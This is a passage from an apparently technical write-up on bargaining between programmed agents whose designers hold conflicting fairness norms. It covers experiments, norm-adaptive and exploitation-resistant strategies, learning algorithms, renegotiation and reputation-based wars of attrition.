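A shared habit doesn't always last. In *Focal Points and Bargaining*, Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993) used ten practice games against a computer to train each group of 12 people to follow one of four rules. The players then played 40 games against each other, in which two players demanded lottery tickets at the same time and got nothing if their demands were too high. The egalitarian solution gave each player 4.1 tickets, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gave them 6.8 and 3.4, the Nash solution gave them 8.4 and 2.9, and maximizing the total gave them 9.9 and 2.1.

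The groups could start near any of the four outcomes, but those trained on the egalitarian solution or the largest sum drifted away from it, and the groups ended close to an equilibrium of the game. The design favoured the Nash solution because demands slightly beyond the frontier still had some chance of success. Each player had to weigh a larger demand against a higher risk of getting nothing, and the outcomes where neither player would gain by changing their demand lie near the Nash solution. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution was also close to an equilibrium, so the experiment couldn't properly test whether players would keep following that rule when incentives worked against it.

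When Binmore and colleagues asked the players afterwards what was fair, the typical answer was close to what their group had been demanding by the end. The players had alternated between the two roles, so none had a lasting interest in a rule that favoured one over the other. They seem to have come to regard their group's usual practice as fair.

In both training experiments, everyone in a group had learned the same rule. A closer human equivalent of cross-play would pair people who had learned an equal-money rule with people who had learned an equal-chances rule.

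### Meeting in between

When two rules compete, people don't always choose one or the other. Isoni and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Mehta and colleagues in which two players received four playing cards each and could earn £10 by pooling their four aces. Each player separately demanded a share of the money, and both got nothing if their demands totalled more than £10. If one player held three aces and the other held one, they could split the money equally or in proportion to their aces (£7.50 and £2.50).

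Among players with one ace, 48% demanded £5 and 33% demanded £2.50. Among those with three aces, 52% demanded £5, 24% demanded £6, and only 12% demanded £7.50. A demand of £6 is a compromise between the two rules, but it still fails if the other player demands £5. If we paired these players at random, demands for £6 or £7.50 would clash with demands for £5 in about 17% of pairs.

Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018) studied bargaining where equality could conflict with the largest total. Participants avoided equal earnings if another outcome gave someone more and no one less. Many pairs also preferred an unequal outcome with a larger total to an equal one, even when the equal one was efficient. Their choices showed a compromise effect that violated contraction independence. The Nash, egalitarian and utilitarian rules all satisfy this axiom, so none of them fully describes what participants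 did.

### Each side's idea of fairness

People also tend to find a rule fairer when it benefits them. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) tested this in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, using two experiments where pairs negotiated and any delay led to a strike that cost both sides money. In the first experiment, negotiators' judgements of a fair outcome favoured their own side.

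*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) observes that many legal negotiations also fail, even though the costs and risks of going to court should encourage people to settle. It cites a study of asbestos lawsuits in which the plaintiffs received only 37 cents of every dollar the two sides spent. If each side sincerely believes that a fair judge would favour it, each may reject an offer that the other considers generous.

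A link between bias and failure could mean only that difficult disputes produce both. *Debiasing Biased Litigants* (1997) describes earlier research that found larger biases where parties were less likely to agree, and a later study that found the bias causes negotiations to fail. If it does, reducing the bias should also reduce failures, so the paper tests an intervention to correct negotiators' judgements. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review this research in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* and conclude that such interventions can work. They trace the bias to people evaluating information selectively, and report evidence of it from negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

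People can also argue from history. Gächter and Riedl argue that entitlements based on past claims, custom or the status quo act as a "moral property right" that influences bargaining even when it has no legal force. But people with a strong claim don't always press it. In the card experiment, most players who had contributed three of the four aces didn't demand three quarters of the money.

### Punishment and retaliation

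People will give up money to punish an offer they consider unfair. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the other player rejects it, both get nothing. Isoni and colleagues report that offers often average between 40% and 50% of the money and people often reject offers below 20%. Someone who rejects an offer of $1 out of $10 loses that dollar but costs the proposer $9.

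The game ends there, so the proposer can't retaliate. In *Normative Conflict and Feuds*, Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012) studied groups whose members could punish each other over contributions to a shared project, and could then punish back. When members benefited unequally from the project, equal contributions and equal earnings became rival rules. Punishment was then more likely to provoke retaliation than when the rules didn't conflict. Someone who has followed one reasonable rule may see punishment under another as an attack, as Row's agent does in round 9 of the clash.

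### From people to programmed agents

Self-serving judgements could affect programmed agents through the people who design them. Row's company may sincerely believe that equal gains are fair, while Column's may believe the same of the Nash solution. Their agents would then clash, even if neither company was trying to take advantage of the other and the agents had no bias of their own.

The failure rates are harder to apply to agents. In the lottery experiments, at least two thirds of negotiations succeeded in every condition, while the clash in the running example always ends in mutual defection. People could revise their demands as they negotiated, and the *Nash Bargaining* slides report a clear deadline effect, with many agreements coming just before time ran out. A strategy that always enforces the same target can't respond to a deadline by accepting less.

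The players in the lottery experiments could also send each other messages about anything except their identities. Even one message can strongly affect which outcome players reach. Isoni and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues using a battle of the sexes in which each player earned 600 points from their preferred outcome and 200 from the other. Without messages, pairs reached the first player's preferred outcome in 19% of games. When that player could send a non-binding message about their intended move, the second player usually accepted the less favourable outcome, and the figure rose to 96%. An agent with a fixed strategy would ignore such a message, so a message channel would help only if the agent's designers had also given it a rule for changing its target.

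## Agents that can switch principles, and how they are exploited

Stastny and colleagues call an agent norm-adaptive if it can follow different norms depending on the history of play. They designed one by extending the tit-for-tat agent from their experiments, which enforced a single welfare function, so that it can choose from a set of them.

### Checking for another principle before punishing

The agent works in four steps.

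1. The designer lists the welfare functions that the agent may follow.
2. The agent starts with one of them, either at random or in an order of preference that the designer sets.
3. If the other player's moves don't fit this function, the agent checks whether that player is simply following a different one. If so, it draws again from its own set.
4. If the moves look like defection, the agent punishes them, just as the original version did.

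The agent checks for a different principle first, so it doesn't punish a partner for having another idea of fairness. The random draw in step 3 helps when two flexible agents notice a mismatch. If each switched to the other's function, they would still not match. If each draws from the same two functions with equal probability, they match half the time on average.

Stastny and colleagues suggest that an agent could give more weight to functions that its partner probably uses, or to functions that it prefers. Favouring its own preferences makes agreement slower. If two agents have different favourites and each gives its own a weight of 90%, only 18% of draws match.

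In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, pairs of agents failed to coordinate only when their sets shared no function. The results in the asymmetric Coin Game were less clear. The table gives the normalised scores, which run from 0 (complete failure) to 1.

| | Second agent: sum only | Second agent: inequity-averse only | Second agent: both functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: sum only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
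| **First agent: inequity-averse only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **First agent: both functions** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The lowest score, 0.12, rises to 0.69 if the second agent becomes flexible and to 0.91 if the first does. The gap between 0.69 and 0.91 probably comes partly from the principle the pair settles on, since two sum-maximisers score only 0.82 and two inequity-averse agents score 0.95. Flexibility can also lower the score of agents that already agree, which falls from 0.82 to 0.69 when the second of two sum-maximisers becomes flexible.

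In the running example, it also matters which agent is flexible, because permanent punishments leave little time to switch. Suppose Column's agent starts with the Nash schedule but also accepts the egalitarian one. In round 8, after seven rounds of mutual cooperation, Row defects as the egalitarian schedule requires. Column's agent recognises that schedule, switches to it, and cooperates in round 9. From then on the players average 2.11 each.

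Now suppose that only Row's agent is flexible, and that it starts with the egalitarian schedule. It defects in round 8, and Column's agent starts to punish in round 9. The punishment is the first sign to Row's agent that Column's agent is following another principle, and by then Column's agent will never cooperate again. Row's agent could avoid this by starting with the Nash schedule, but then it would never find out whether Column's agent would have accepted the egalitarian one.

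### The announcement game

Agents could avoid such accidents by comparing their principles before they play. In their March 2021 draft, Stastny and colleagues describe a protocol in which each agent announces the welfare functions it is willing to follow. If the two sets overlap, the protocol picks a function at random from the overlap and both agents follow it. Otherwise, each agent follows a default policy, which here is to play for its own side's favourite outcome.

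The draft applies this to asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, using the same two welfare functions as the experiments. An agent insists if it announces only the function that favours its own side, and is flexible if it announces both.

| | Column insists on Stravinsky | Column is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Row insists on Bach** | (0, 0) | (4, 1) |
| **Row is flexible** | (2, 2) | (3, 1.5) |

This table has the same structure as the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Each player does best by insisting while the other is flexible, and worst if both insist. Two flexible agents get (3, 1.5), but this isn't an equilibrium, because either player could do better by insisting alone. Row would get 4 instead of 3, and Column would get 2 instead of 1.5.

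In the two equilibria without randomising, one player insists and the other gives way. In a third equilibrium, each player insists one time in three, so they clash in one game out of nine. The expected payoffs are then about 2.67 for Row and 1.33 for Column, both lower than if the players had agreed to be flexible.

The draft compares this with a game of pure coordination, in which both players get 1 if they choose the same option and nothing otherwise. Announcing both options is never worse than announcing one, whatever the other player does, because neither player cares which option they end up with. In Bach or Stravinsky they do care, so a player who would accept either option gives the other a reason to hold out for the one they prefer.

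This qualifies a claim in the later paper, where Stastny and colleagues say that neither player does worse if one of them adds functions to its agent's set. The claim is true if the other agent insists on a single function. But if Column is already flexible, Row's payoff falls from 4 to 3 when Row becomes flexible too.

Stastny and colleagues call this problem a trade-off between exploitability and robustness, where robustness means cooperating well with partners that follow other principles. The trade-off follows from the upper limit on what mismatched agents can earn in equilibrium. An agent that lets its partner earn more than this limit rewards the partner for insisting on its own principle. In the table, Column's flexible agent lets Row earn 4, although Column's own target would give Row only 2.

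A designer may still prefer a flexible agent. In the running example, the payoffs in the announcement game are (2.11, 2.11) if only Row insists, (1.75, 3.5) if only Column does, and about (1.93, 2.81) on average if both are flexible. In the equilibrium where both players randomise, Row insists about 25% of the time and Column about 9%, so they clash in 2% of games. By comparison, when each principal had to commit to a single target, the agents had different targets about half the time in the random equilibrium.

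Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol has other weaknesses. Picking at random between two efficient outcomes can be inefficient on average. In the running example, the flexible pair's payoffs of (1.93, 2.81) are worse for both players than cooperating in every round. The players may also disagree about the odds. With many welfare functions to choose from, it is harder to say which sets a reasonable agent should announce.

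### Refusing just often enough

A flexible agent is easy to exploit because the other side loses nothing by insisting on the outcome it prefers. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) looked for a way to make concessions without rewarding the player who demands them. In his example, two players play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

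Suppose Ann considers (12, 12) fair, while Bob sincerely considers (11, 13) fair. If Ann accepts (11, 13), she gives everyone she deals with a reason to adopt an idea of fairness that suits them. But she can safely accept (10, 11), because Bob gets less than the 12 he would have had by accepting her view. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than under the fair one. Each player could prepare a list of such bargains, each slightly more unfair to that player and slightly worse for the other, and work down it until the two lists meet.

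Yudkowsky added random acceptance to the 2013 post's method in a later work of fiction, *planecrash*. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) applies this version to several games. In an ultimatum game over $10, a responder that considers $5 fair but is offered $4 accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer, which asked for $6, therefore expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better with an even split.

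The same calculation works for other demands. Let *D* be what the other player demands for itself, *F* what the responder considers fair for that player, and *T* what that player gets after a refusal. The demand doesn't pay if the responder accepts it with a probability *p* that satisfies

*p* < (*F* − *T*) / (*D* − *T*)

The worse a refusal is for the player making an unfair demand, the less often the responder needs to refuse in order to make the demand unprofitable. In the post's version of Chicken, a driver who never swerves gets 5 if the other driver swerves, both get −100 if they crash, and the fair payoff is 2. The other driver can swerve up to 102/105 of the time, or about 97%, without giving the first driver more than the fair payoff on average.

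In the running example, suppose Row considers the egalitarian target fair, which gives Column 2.11, and Column demands the Nash target, which gives it 3.5. If Row refuses, Column gets nothing, so the limit is 2.11/3.5, or slightly more than 60%.

| What happens | Row's average | Column's average |
|---|---|---|
| Column demands the Nash target, and Row always accepts | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| Column demands the Nash target, and Row accepts 60% of the time | 1.05 | 2.10 |
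| Column demands the Nash target, and Row never accepts | 0 | 0 |
| Column accepts the egalitarian target | 2.11 | 2.11 |

If Column makes the demand anyway, Row gets 0.70 less per round than by always accepting, but much more than by always refusing. In return, Column's principal has no reason to deploy an agent that demands the Nash target, since doing so would get it 2.10 instead of 2.11.

Whether Row benefits overall depends on how many of its counterparts will demand the Nash target whatever Row does. Suppose the rest demand it only if they gain from it. Accepting 60% of the time is then better for Row than always accepting, as long as fewer than about 34% of its counterparts are in the first group. Never accepting is better than always accepting only if that share is below 17%.

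Under this rule, Row's agent should make its random choice once, before play starts. If it accepted the Nash schedule at first and refused it in some later cycles, an agent with permanent punishments would respond to the first refusal by defecting forever.

The refusal also has to be final. Suppose Column can demand the Nash target, wait for Row's answer, and propose the egalitarian target if Row refuses. Column then gets 3.5 in 60% of cases and 2.11 in the other 40%, an average of about 2.94, so it gains from the demand after all. Commenters on the 2024 post raised this problem and found no simple solution. A counterpart may have a good reason for improving its offer, such as new information, and an agent that rejected every improved offer would miss useful agreements.

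Row's agent also needs to know what the demand is worth to Column. If it believes that Column gets 6 from defecting alone, when the true figure is 8, it values Column's demand at 3.3 and accepts it 64% of the time. Column then averages 2.24, more than it would get under the egalitarian target. The 2024 post recommends refusing altogether if the agent knows nothing about the other side's payoffs.

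The post even claims that threatening such an agent is never a good idea. One commenter disagrees, arguing that Column has as much reason to fix its demand regardless of Row's rule as Row has to fix its rule regardless of what Column does, since each wants the other to adapt. If both do so, Row's refusals destroy value without changing Column's behaviour. The rule therefore protects Row only if Column's principal takes it into account when choosing an agent.

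### When both sides refuse some of the time

Column can apply the same rule to Row. Column considers 1.75 fair for Row, while Row's egalitarian target would give Row 2.11, so Column's agent can accept this target slightly less than 83% of the time. Suppose each agent decides at random, before play starts, whether to yield or to insist on its own target.

| | Column yields (83%) | Column insists (17%) |
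|---|---|---|
| **Row yields (60%)** | (2, 3), in 50% of cases | (1.75, 3.5), in 10% |
| **Row insists (40%)** | (2.11, 2.11), in 33% | (0, 0), in 7% |

If both yield, each follows the schedule that favours the other, and they cooperate in every round as long as they ignore harmless deviations. The expected payoffs are then about 1.88 for Row and 2.56 for Column. Against Row's agent, Column would get 2.11 by always insisting and about 2.65 by always yielding. Its occasional refusals to yield therefore reduce its payoff slightly, but they are meant to stop Row from always insisting.

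If the agents punish every move that doesn't match their schedules, two yielding agents also end up in permanent defection. The agents then fail 57% of the time, and the expected payoffs drop to 0.88 and 1.06. So two designers who adopt the rule independently also need a way to settle what happens when both agents yield.

The older version of the idea, with lists of bargains, leads to a different result. One reply to Yudkowsky's post proposes that each player should get the payoff the other considers fair for it. In the running example, this gives Row 1.75 and Column 2.11, which is the upper limit for mismatched agents that enforce these targets in equilibrium. A player's idea of fairness then doesn't affect its own payoff, so neither player gains by exaggerating.

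Another commenter objects that each player could then reduce the other's payoff without reducing its own, perhaps out of spite or by accident. Yudkowsky's lists discourage this, because every step that makes a bargain worse for one side also makes it worse for the other. The penalty can be small, and then the players end up close to (1.75, 2.11). This is still inefficient, since Column could get 3.5 without reducing Row's payoff. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) generalizes the idea by giving each player a "fair set", the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited.

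### Learning which partner the agent faces

So far, each agent has followed a fixed rule about which demands to accept, but an agent could instead learn what kind of partner it has and adapt. Tossou and colleagues list three standard requirements for such learners. The agent should do nearly as well as possible against a chosen class of opponents, get at least its guaranteed payoff against any opponent, and reach an efficient outcome with a copy of itself.

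An agent can meet all three requirements and still fail when egalitarian and Nash agents meet. An opponent with a different target isn't a copy of the agent, and it may not belong to the chosen class. If it doesn't, only the second requirement applies, and mutual defection satisfies that requirement in the running example.

The algorithms S++ and S# by Crandall and colleagues adapt to a wide range of partners by switching between ready-made strategies, called experts. S# also exchanges messages with its partner, and without messages it is identical to S++. Across the games in their study, S# was as effective as human players. These experiments don't guarantee a result against any particular opponent.

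The same flexibility makes S++ exploitable. In the running example, suppose S++ plays as Row against an agent that enforces the Nash target with temporary punishments. The resulting low payoffs reduce S++'s aspiration level until it accepts 1.75 per round. Column's principal then gets the full 3.5 and has no reason to ask for less.

DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, criticise S++ for rewarding such "bully" strategies. Their own algorithm, Lead and Follow Fairly (LAFF), also switches between experts, but it stops giving in when the best it can earn falls below a fairness threshold. The designer chooses this threshold. LAFF knows both players' payoffs and tries its experts in a fixed order:

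1. Learn the best reply to the other player's strategy.
2. Enforce the outcome that is best for itself, using temporary punishments.
3. Learn the best reply again, with a lower standard for success.
4. Enforce the egalitarian outcome.
5. Learn the best reply once more, with a still lower standard.
6. Play the strategy that secures its guaranteed payoff.

The agent moves to the next expert when its average payoff falls too far below the current standard. The margin it allows is wide at first and narrows as evidence accumulates. If a learning expert earns less than the fairness threshold by more than the usual errors of learning would explain, it stops adapting and enforces the egalitarian outcome. The last expert has a similar safeguard for when the other player earns more than its egalitarian payoff.

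DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, with high probability, LAFF's total shortfall after *T* rounds grows roughly as *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The standard for measuring the shortfall depends on the opponent. The table shows what that standard would be if LAFF played as Row in the running example and its fairness threshold were the egalitarian payoff.

| Column's agent | Row's long-run average |
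|---|---|
| A fixed strategy against which Row can earn at least 2.11 | The most Row can earn against that strategy |
| A learner that accepts any enforceable outcome | Close to 2.38, if punishments can last long enough |
| A learner that accepts nothing below its egalitarian payoff | About 2.11 |
| An unpredictable opponent | At least 0 |

A fixed strategy here can react to recent moves, but it must not change over time and must give every move a nonzero probability in every situation. The result for unpredictable opponents does not cover those that would earn more than their egalitarian payoff while Row plays safe, because such opponents might be exploiting Row.

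LAFF also has a guarantee against bullies. The guarantee covers fixed strategies that hold Row below its threshold and would give Column more than its egalitarian payoff even if Row played safe. Against LAFF, such a strategy cannot average more than the egalitarian payoff in the long run. DiGiovanni and Tewari describe LAFF as the first algorithm with proven guarantees for both adaptability and resistance to exploitation.

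An agent that enforces the Nash target falls outside these guarantees. It lets Row earn at most 1.75, so it isn't among the fixed strategies in the table. It also isn't a bully in the formal sense, since it would earn nothing if Row played safe by always defecting. But LAFF treats it like one. LAFF's learning expert can't reach the threshold of 2.11, so LAFF switches to enforcing the egalitarian outcome, and the two agents punish each other. If the Nash agent never gives in, LAFF eventually reaches its last expert and defects forever.

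If the designer lowers the threshold to 1.75, LAFF can accept the Nash schedule, but then Column's principal can profit by insisting on it. The threshold makes the trade-off between robustness and exploitability explicit, but the designer still has to decide how much unfairness to accept. A learner that refuses anything below its Nash payoff isn't covered either, although DiGiovanni and Tewari think they could extend the approach to other standards of fairness.

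Testing what a partner will accept can also leave an agent worse off. DiGiovanni and Tewari describe a Prisoner's Dilemma opponent that might always cooperate, or might defect forever once the agent defects. Defecting is the best reply to the first type, but it permanently ends cooperation with the second, so no algorithm can guarantee the best reply to both. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies in Repeated Games*, show that a learner can't be sure of doing well with every partner that adapts to it, even when both want the same outcome.

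More recent work looks for restrictions that make learning possible. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) starts from regret, which measures how much better a player could have done by playing differently. The usual definition assumes that the other player would still have made the same moves. By that standard, a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma always regrets having cooperated, and two players who minimise their regret end up defecting.

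Liu and colleagues' alternative, repeated policy regret, also accounts for how the opponent would have responded to different play. In their example, two tit-for-tat players who cooperate throughout have little regret of this kind, and each earns 0.6 per round, compared with 0.2 under mutual defection. But they prove that a learner can't keep this regret low without limits on how strongly strategies depend on the distant past. A permanent trigger strategy violates such limits because one early defection changes everything that follows. Under suitable conditions, players who all minimise this regret can learn an equilibrium of the repeated game. In experiments, such players reached more cooperative outcomes in games such as Stag Hunt.

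A learner with low regret of this kind can still be exploited. Suppose Column's agent enforces the Nash target and forgives deviations after a short punishment. The best strategy in hindsight earns Row 1.75 per round, so Row's learner must earn close to that, which it can do by accepting the Nash schedule. The learner then does about as well as it can against Column's strategy, but accepting the schedule also gives Column's principal a reason to choose that strategy.

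## Holding out until the other side gives in

In the clash, both agents defect from round 10 onwards and never reconsider. Either target would give both players more than mutual defection does, so an agent that could reconsider would have good reason to stop defecting. It would also have a reason to wait, because the other agent might stop first and accept the waiting agent's target.

### Why players might abandon a punishment

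In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), Farrell and Maskin object to punishments that hurt both sides. Suppose Row and Column agree to cooperate in every round and to defect forever if either cheats, and Column then cheats once. Row could propose that they overlook it and carry on. Both would do better than under permanent defection, so Column has little reason to fear the threat.

Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if there is no history of play after which both players would prefer what the same equilibrium prescribes after some other history. It is strongly renegotiation-proof if there is also no history after which both would prefer to switch to another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. An equilibrium in which players punish cheating with permanent mutual defection fails even the weak test, because both players would rather continue as if nobody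 had cheated.

But a punishment needn't hurt the player who imposes it. Suppose that after cheating, Column has to cooperate for two rounds while Row defects. Column gets −1 instead of 3 in each of these rounds, so it loses 8 points, more than the 5 it gained by cheating. Row gets 2.5 instead of 2, so it doesn't want to renegotiate. Column accepts the punishment because refusing would restart it.

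Farrell and Maskin show that with such punishments, every enforceable outcome of their Prisoner's Dilemma passes the weak test if the players are patient enough. The same is true in the running example, because a lone defector gets more than it would from any enforceable outcome. In other games the test rules out very unequal deals. In Farrell and Maskin's example of two firms competing on price, each firm must get almost a third of the joint profit.

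Renegotiation-proofness therefore doesn't determine which target Row and Column should choose. The egalitarian and Nash targets both pass even the strong test, since each is efficient and the players can enforce it with efficient punishments. Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, reach a similar conclusion for players who can also pay each other. If the players are patient and have enough wealth, every efficient outcome that gives each of them more than its threat payoff is strongly renegotiation-proof.

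The gentler punishments don't prevent the clash either, because they require the offender to cooperate while the other player defects. Each agent regards the other as the offender and waits for it to cooperate, so both defect, as they did with the original trigger strategies.

### Agreeing on what to do instead

Farrell and Maskin assume that the players can easily negotiate a credible agreement that no other credible agreement would improve on for both. This is reasonable if the players already share a target and only need to return to it, but Row and Column have never shared one. They both want to leave (0, 0), but Row wants to move to (2.11, 2.11) and Column to (1.75, 3.5), the same disagreement that started the fight.

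Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, makes the same point about trade wars, arguing that once a costly conflict has begun, renegotiating the old terms has the same structure as bargaining over a new benefit. Miller and Watson depart from the earlier literature on renegotiation by modelling the negotiation explicitly, including what happens if the players disagree. In their theory, how well the players can do depends critically on their relative bargaining power. Two companies that disagree about fairness may also disagree about how much bargaining power each has.

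### How long each side would wait

Two agents are in a war of attrition if each can give in at any time but would rather the other gave in first. Suppose that both defect until one accepts the other's target, and that both then keep to that target. The agents must discount future payoffs for waiting to matter, because a finite delay doesn't change a long-run average. With a discount rate of *r* per round, a payoff *t* rounds from now is worth e<sup>−*rt*</sup> times the same payoff today.

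In one equilibrium, each agent gives in at random, at a rate that makes the other indifferent between giving in now and waiting a little longer. The rate is the chance per unit of time that an agent gives in, given that it hasn't already.

1. By giving in, Row gets 1.75 per round. Putting this off for a short time costs Row 1.75*r* per unit of time.
2. If Column gives in first, Row gets 19/9 instead of 1.75, a gain of about 0.36. Row is indifferent if Column's rate, *λ*<sub>C</sub>, satisfies 1.75*r* = *λ*<sub>C</sub>(19/9 − 1.75), so *λ*<sub>C</sub> ≈ 4.85*r*.
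3. By giving in, Column gets 19/9, and it gets 3.5 if Row gives in first. Column is indifferent if (19/9)*r* = *λ*<sub>R</sub>(3.5 − 19/9), so *λ*<sub>R</sub> = 1.52*r*.

Column gives in about three times as fast as Row, although Column has more to gain from winning. This is because the rate at which each agent gives in depends on the other agent's payoffs. Row gains so little from winning that it will hold out only if Column is likely to give in soon.

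The first concession comes after 0.157/*r* rounds on average, or about four rounds with a discount factor of 0.96. Column gives in first 76% of the time, and the players then follow the egalitarian schedule. The other 24% of the time, they follow the Nash schedule.

Without any delay, these odds would give Row 2.02 and Column 2.44 on average. The delay reduces both averages by about 14%, to exactly (1.75, 2.11). Each player therefore gets no more than it would have got by surrendering at the start. These payoffs also equal the upper limit for mismatched agents that enforce their targets in equilibrium.

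This war of attrition has other equilibria too. If both sides expect one player never to give in, the other should give in at once. The payoffs alone don't determine whether the player who holds out is Row or Column.

### What stubborn agents change

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) obtain a single prediction by adding a small probability that each player is an inflexible type, who always makes the same demand and never accepts less. A flexible player can pretend to be inflexible, and the other player can find out only by waiting. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer report that people do imitate inflexible bargainers in laboratory experiments based on this model.

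The doubt also puts an agent that offers a compromise at a disadvantage. If Row's agent proposed mutual cooperation, it would reveal that it is flexible, while Column's agent might still be inflexible. Abreu and Gul show that when players can make offers frequently, the first one to reveal its flexibility gives in completely at that moment or almost immediately afterwards. An agent therefore keeps repeating its original demand until it is ready to give in.

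The concession rates are the same as before, but the waiting now has to end. Only flexible agents give in, so the longer an agent holds out, the more likely it is to be inflexible. If Column is inflexible with probability *z* and never gives in at the start, a flexible Column will have conceded by time −ln(*z*)/*λ*<sub>C</sub>. The corresponding time for Row is −ln(*z*)/*λ*<sub>R</sub>, about three times as long.

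These two times can't differ in equilibrium. Once Column had proved to be inflexible, a flexible Row would give in at once. A flexible Column would foresee this and, just before that moment, would stop giving in and wait for Row to do so. To make the times equal, Row has to give in with positive probability at the start. If Row then holds out, Column can infer that Row is more likely to be inflexible, so Row needs less time to prove that it is.

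Levin (2006), in lecture notes also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, derives the size of this initial concession. If both agents are inflexible with probability *z*, Row gives in at once with probability

1 − *z*<sup>1 − *λ*<sub>R</sub>/*λ*<sub>C</sub></sup> ≈ 1 − *z*<sup>0.69</sup>

| Chance that each agent is inflexible | Row gives in at once | Expected payoff of a flexible Column | Both are inflexible |
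|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 2.64 | 25% |
| 10% | 79% | 3.21 | 1% |
| 1% | 96% | 3.44 | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 3.49 | 0.0001% |

A flexible Row expects 1.75 in every case. As inflexible agents become rarer, the delay before the players settle on the Nash target shrinks to almost nothing. If both agents are inflexible, they defect forever, as in the original clash.

The result depends on how likely each side is thought to be inflexible. If Column has a 1% chance of being inflexible, Row needs about a 24% chance to avoid having to give in at the start. A company with a strong record of never changing its agents' targets could therefore get the other side to accept the egalitarian solution.

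### Why the Nash target wins

Row gives in to the Nash target because of a general rule about the product of the gains. Suppose Row's target is (*x*, *y*) and Column's is (*x*′, *y*′), where each player prefers its own. By the same steps as before, the rates are

*λ*<sub>C</sub> = *rx*′ / (*x* − *x*′)  and  *λ*<sub>R</sub> = *ry* / (*y*′ − *y*)

Cross-multiplying shows that *λ*<sub>C</sub> is larger than *λ*<sub>R</sub> exactly when *x*′*y*′ is larger than *xy*. If both agents are equally patient and equally unlikely to be inflexible, the side whose target has the smaller product must give in. In the example, the product is 4.46 for the egalitarian target and 6.125 for the Nash target. The Nash bargaining solution has the largest product, so no other target can beat it.

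Under the rule, Row also takes a risk by insisting on equal gains. Column's agent could demand more than the Nash target and still win as long as the product of the gains stayed above 4.46, so its demand could come close to (0.84, 5.33). If Row's agent enforced the Nash target instead, any larger demand by Column would have a smaller product, and Column would have to give in.

*Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) extends this kind of reasoning to repeated games. In each round, the players choose moves in the stage game and make demands. Either player can accept the other's demand at any time, and an enforceable contract then fixes the payoffs for the rest of the game. Stubborn types can follow complicated strategies, such as becoming more aggressive over time or punishing the other side for improving its offer.

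Without stubborn types, almost any efficient division of the gains can occur in equilibrium. With a rich set of such types, each very unlikely, the payoffs approach those of Nash's 1953 theory of bargaining with threats. In that theory, each player first chooses a threat, which is what it will do if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution then uses the payoffs from these threats as the disagreement point. A player can secure almost its payoff under this theory by demanding its share in every round and carrying out its threat until the other side accepts.

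In the running example, each player's best threat is to defect, so the prediction is the Nash target, (1.75, 3.5). In other games, the best threat may differ from the harshest punishment, because the player making the threat must also consider its own losses. Suppose Column could also sabotage the relationship, which would give Row −2 and Column −1 whatever Row did. The threat point would become (−2, 0), and the Nash solution based on it would be (0.75, 5.5). But if Column carried out its threat while Row defected, the players would get (−2, −1). Nash bargaining with threats starts from those payoffs and gives (1, 5).

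Column would still do better than the 3.5 it gets without the threat of sabotage. Its agent would therefore have to sabotage Row in every round until Row gave in. This might suit Column's company if Row nearly always gave in at once, but two inflexible agents could do more damage than permanent defection would.

### Whether designers should rely on this

The reputational argument gives a company a selfish reason to choose the Nash target, even if it doesn't consider that target fair. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) supports the same solution with a different argument, based on Nash's suggestion for selecting an equilibrium in his 1953 game, and extends it to repeated games with contracts. But the 2007 result depends on several assumptions that two companies' agents may not satisfy.

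One assumption is that accepted contracts are enforceable. The calculations for Row and Column also depended on a concession settling the matter permanently. If an agent can't guarantee the other side a share of the future gains, conceding may only lead to another dispute. Abreu and Pearce note that once both players have revealed that they are flexible without a contract, they are back in the ordinary repeated game with all its equilibria.

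The players must also have the same discount rate. If they don't, each agent's concession rate is proportional to the other player's discount rate, so Row's agent would stop being the weaker one if Column's discount rate were more than about 3.2 times Row's. Abreu and Gul similarly find that patience helps when two players divide a fixed surplus. As inflexible types become very rare, the players' shares become inversely proportional to their discount rates.

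The prediction also holds only in the limit where stubbornness is very unlikely. That may be a reasonable assumption about people, but a programmed agent with a fixed trigger strategy is stubborn by design. If half of all agents were stubborn, Row would give in at once only 38% of the time, and a quarter of pairs would fight forever.

Perhaps the most fragile assumption is that stubborn players truthfully announce their type before play begins. A flexible player may lie, but its opponent then has to consider only that the announcement is true or that the player is flexible. Wolitzky (2011), in *Indeterminacy of Reputation Effects in Repeated Games with Contracts*, drops the assumption of truthful announcements and finds that almost any efficient division can become possible again.

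Wolitzky's example is a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. If the only stubborn type defects and demands 1, both flexible players get 1. If nine out of ten stubborn players are instead a "soft" type, which makes the same demand but gives in at a random time, a flexible player can get anything between 0.1 and 1.9 in equilibrium.

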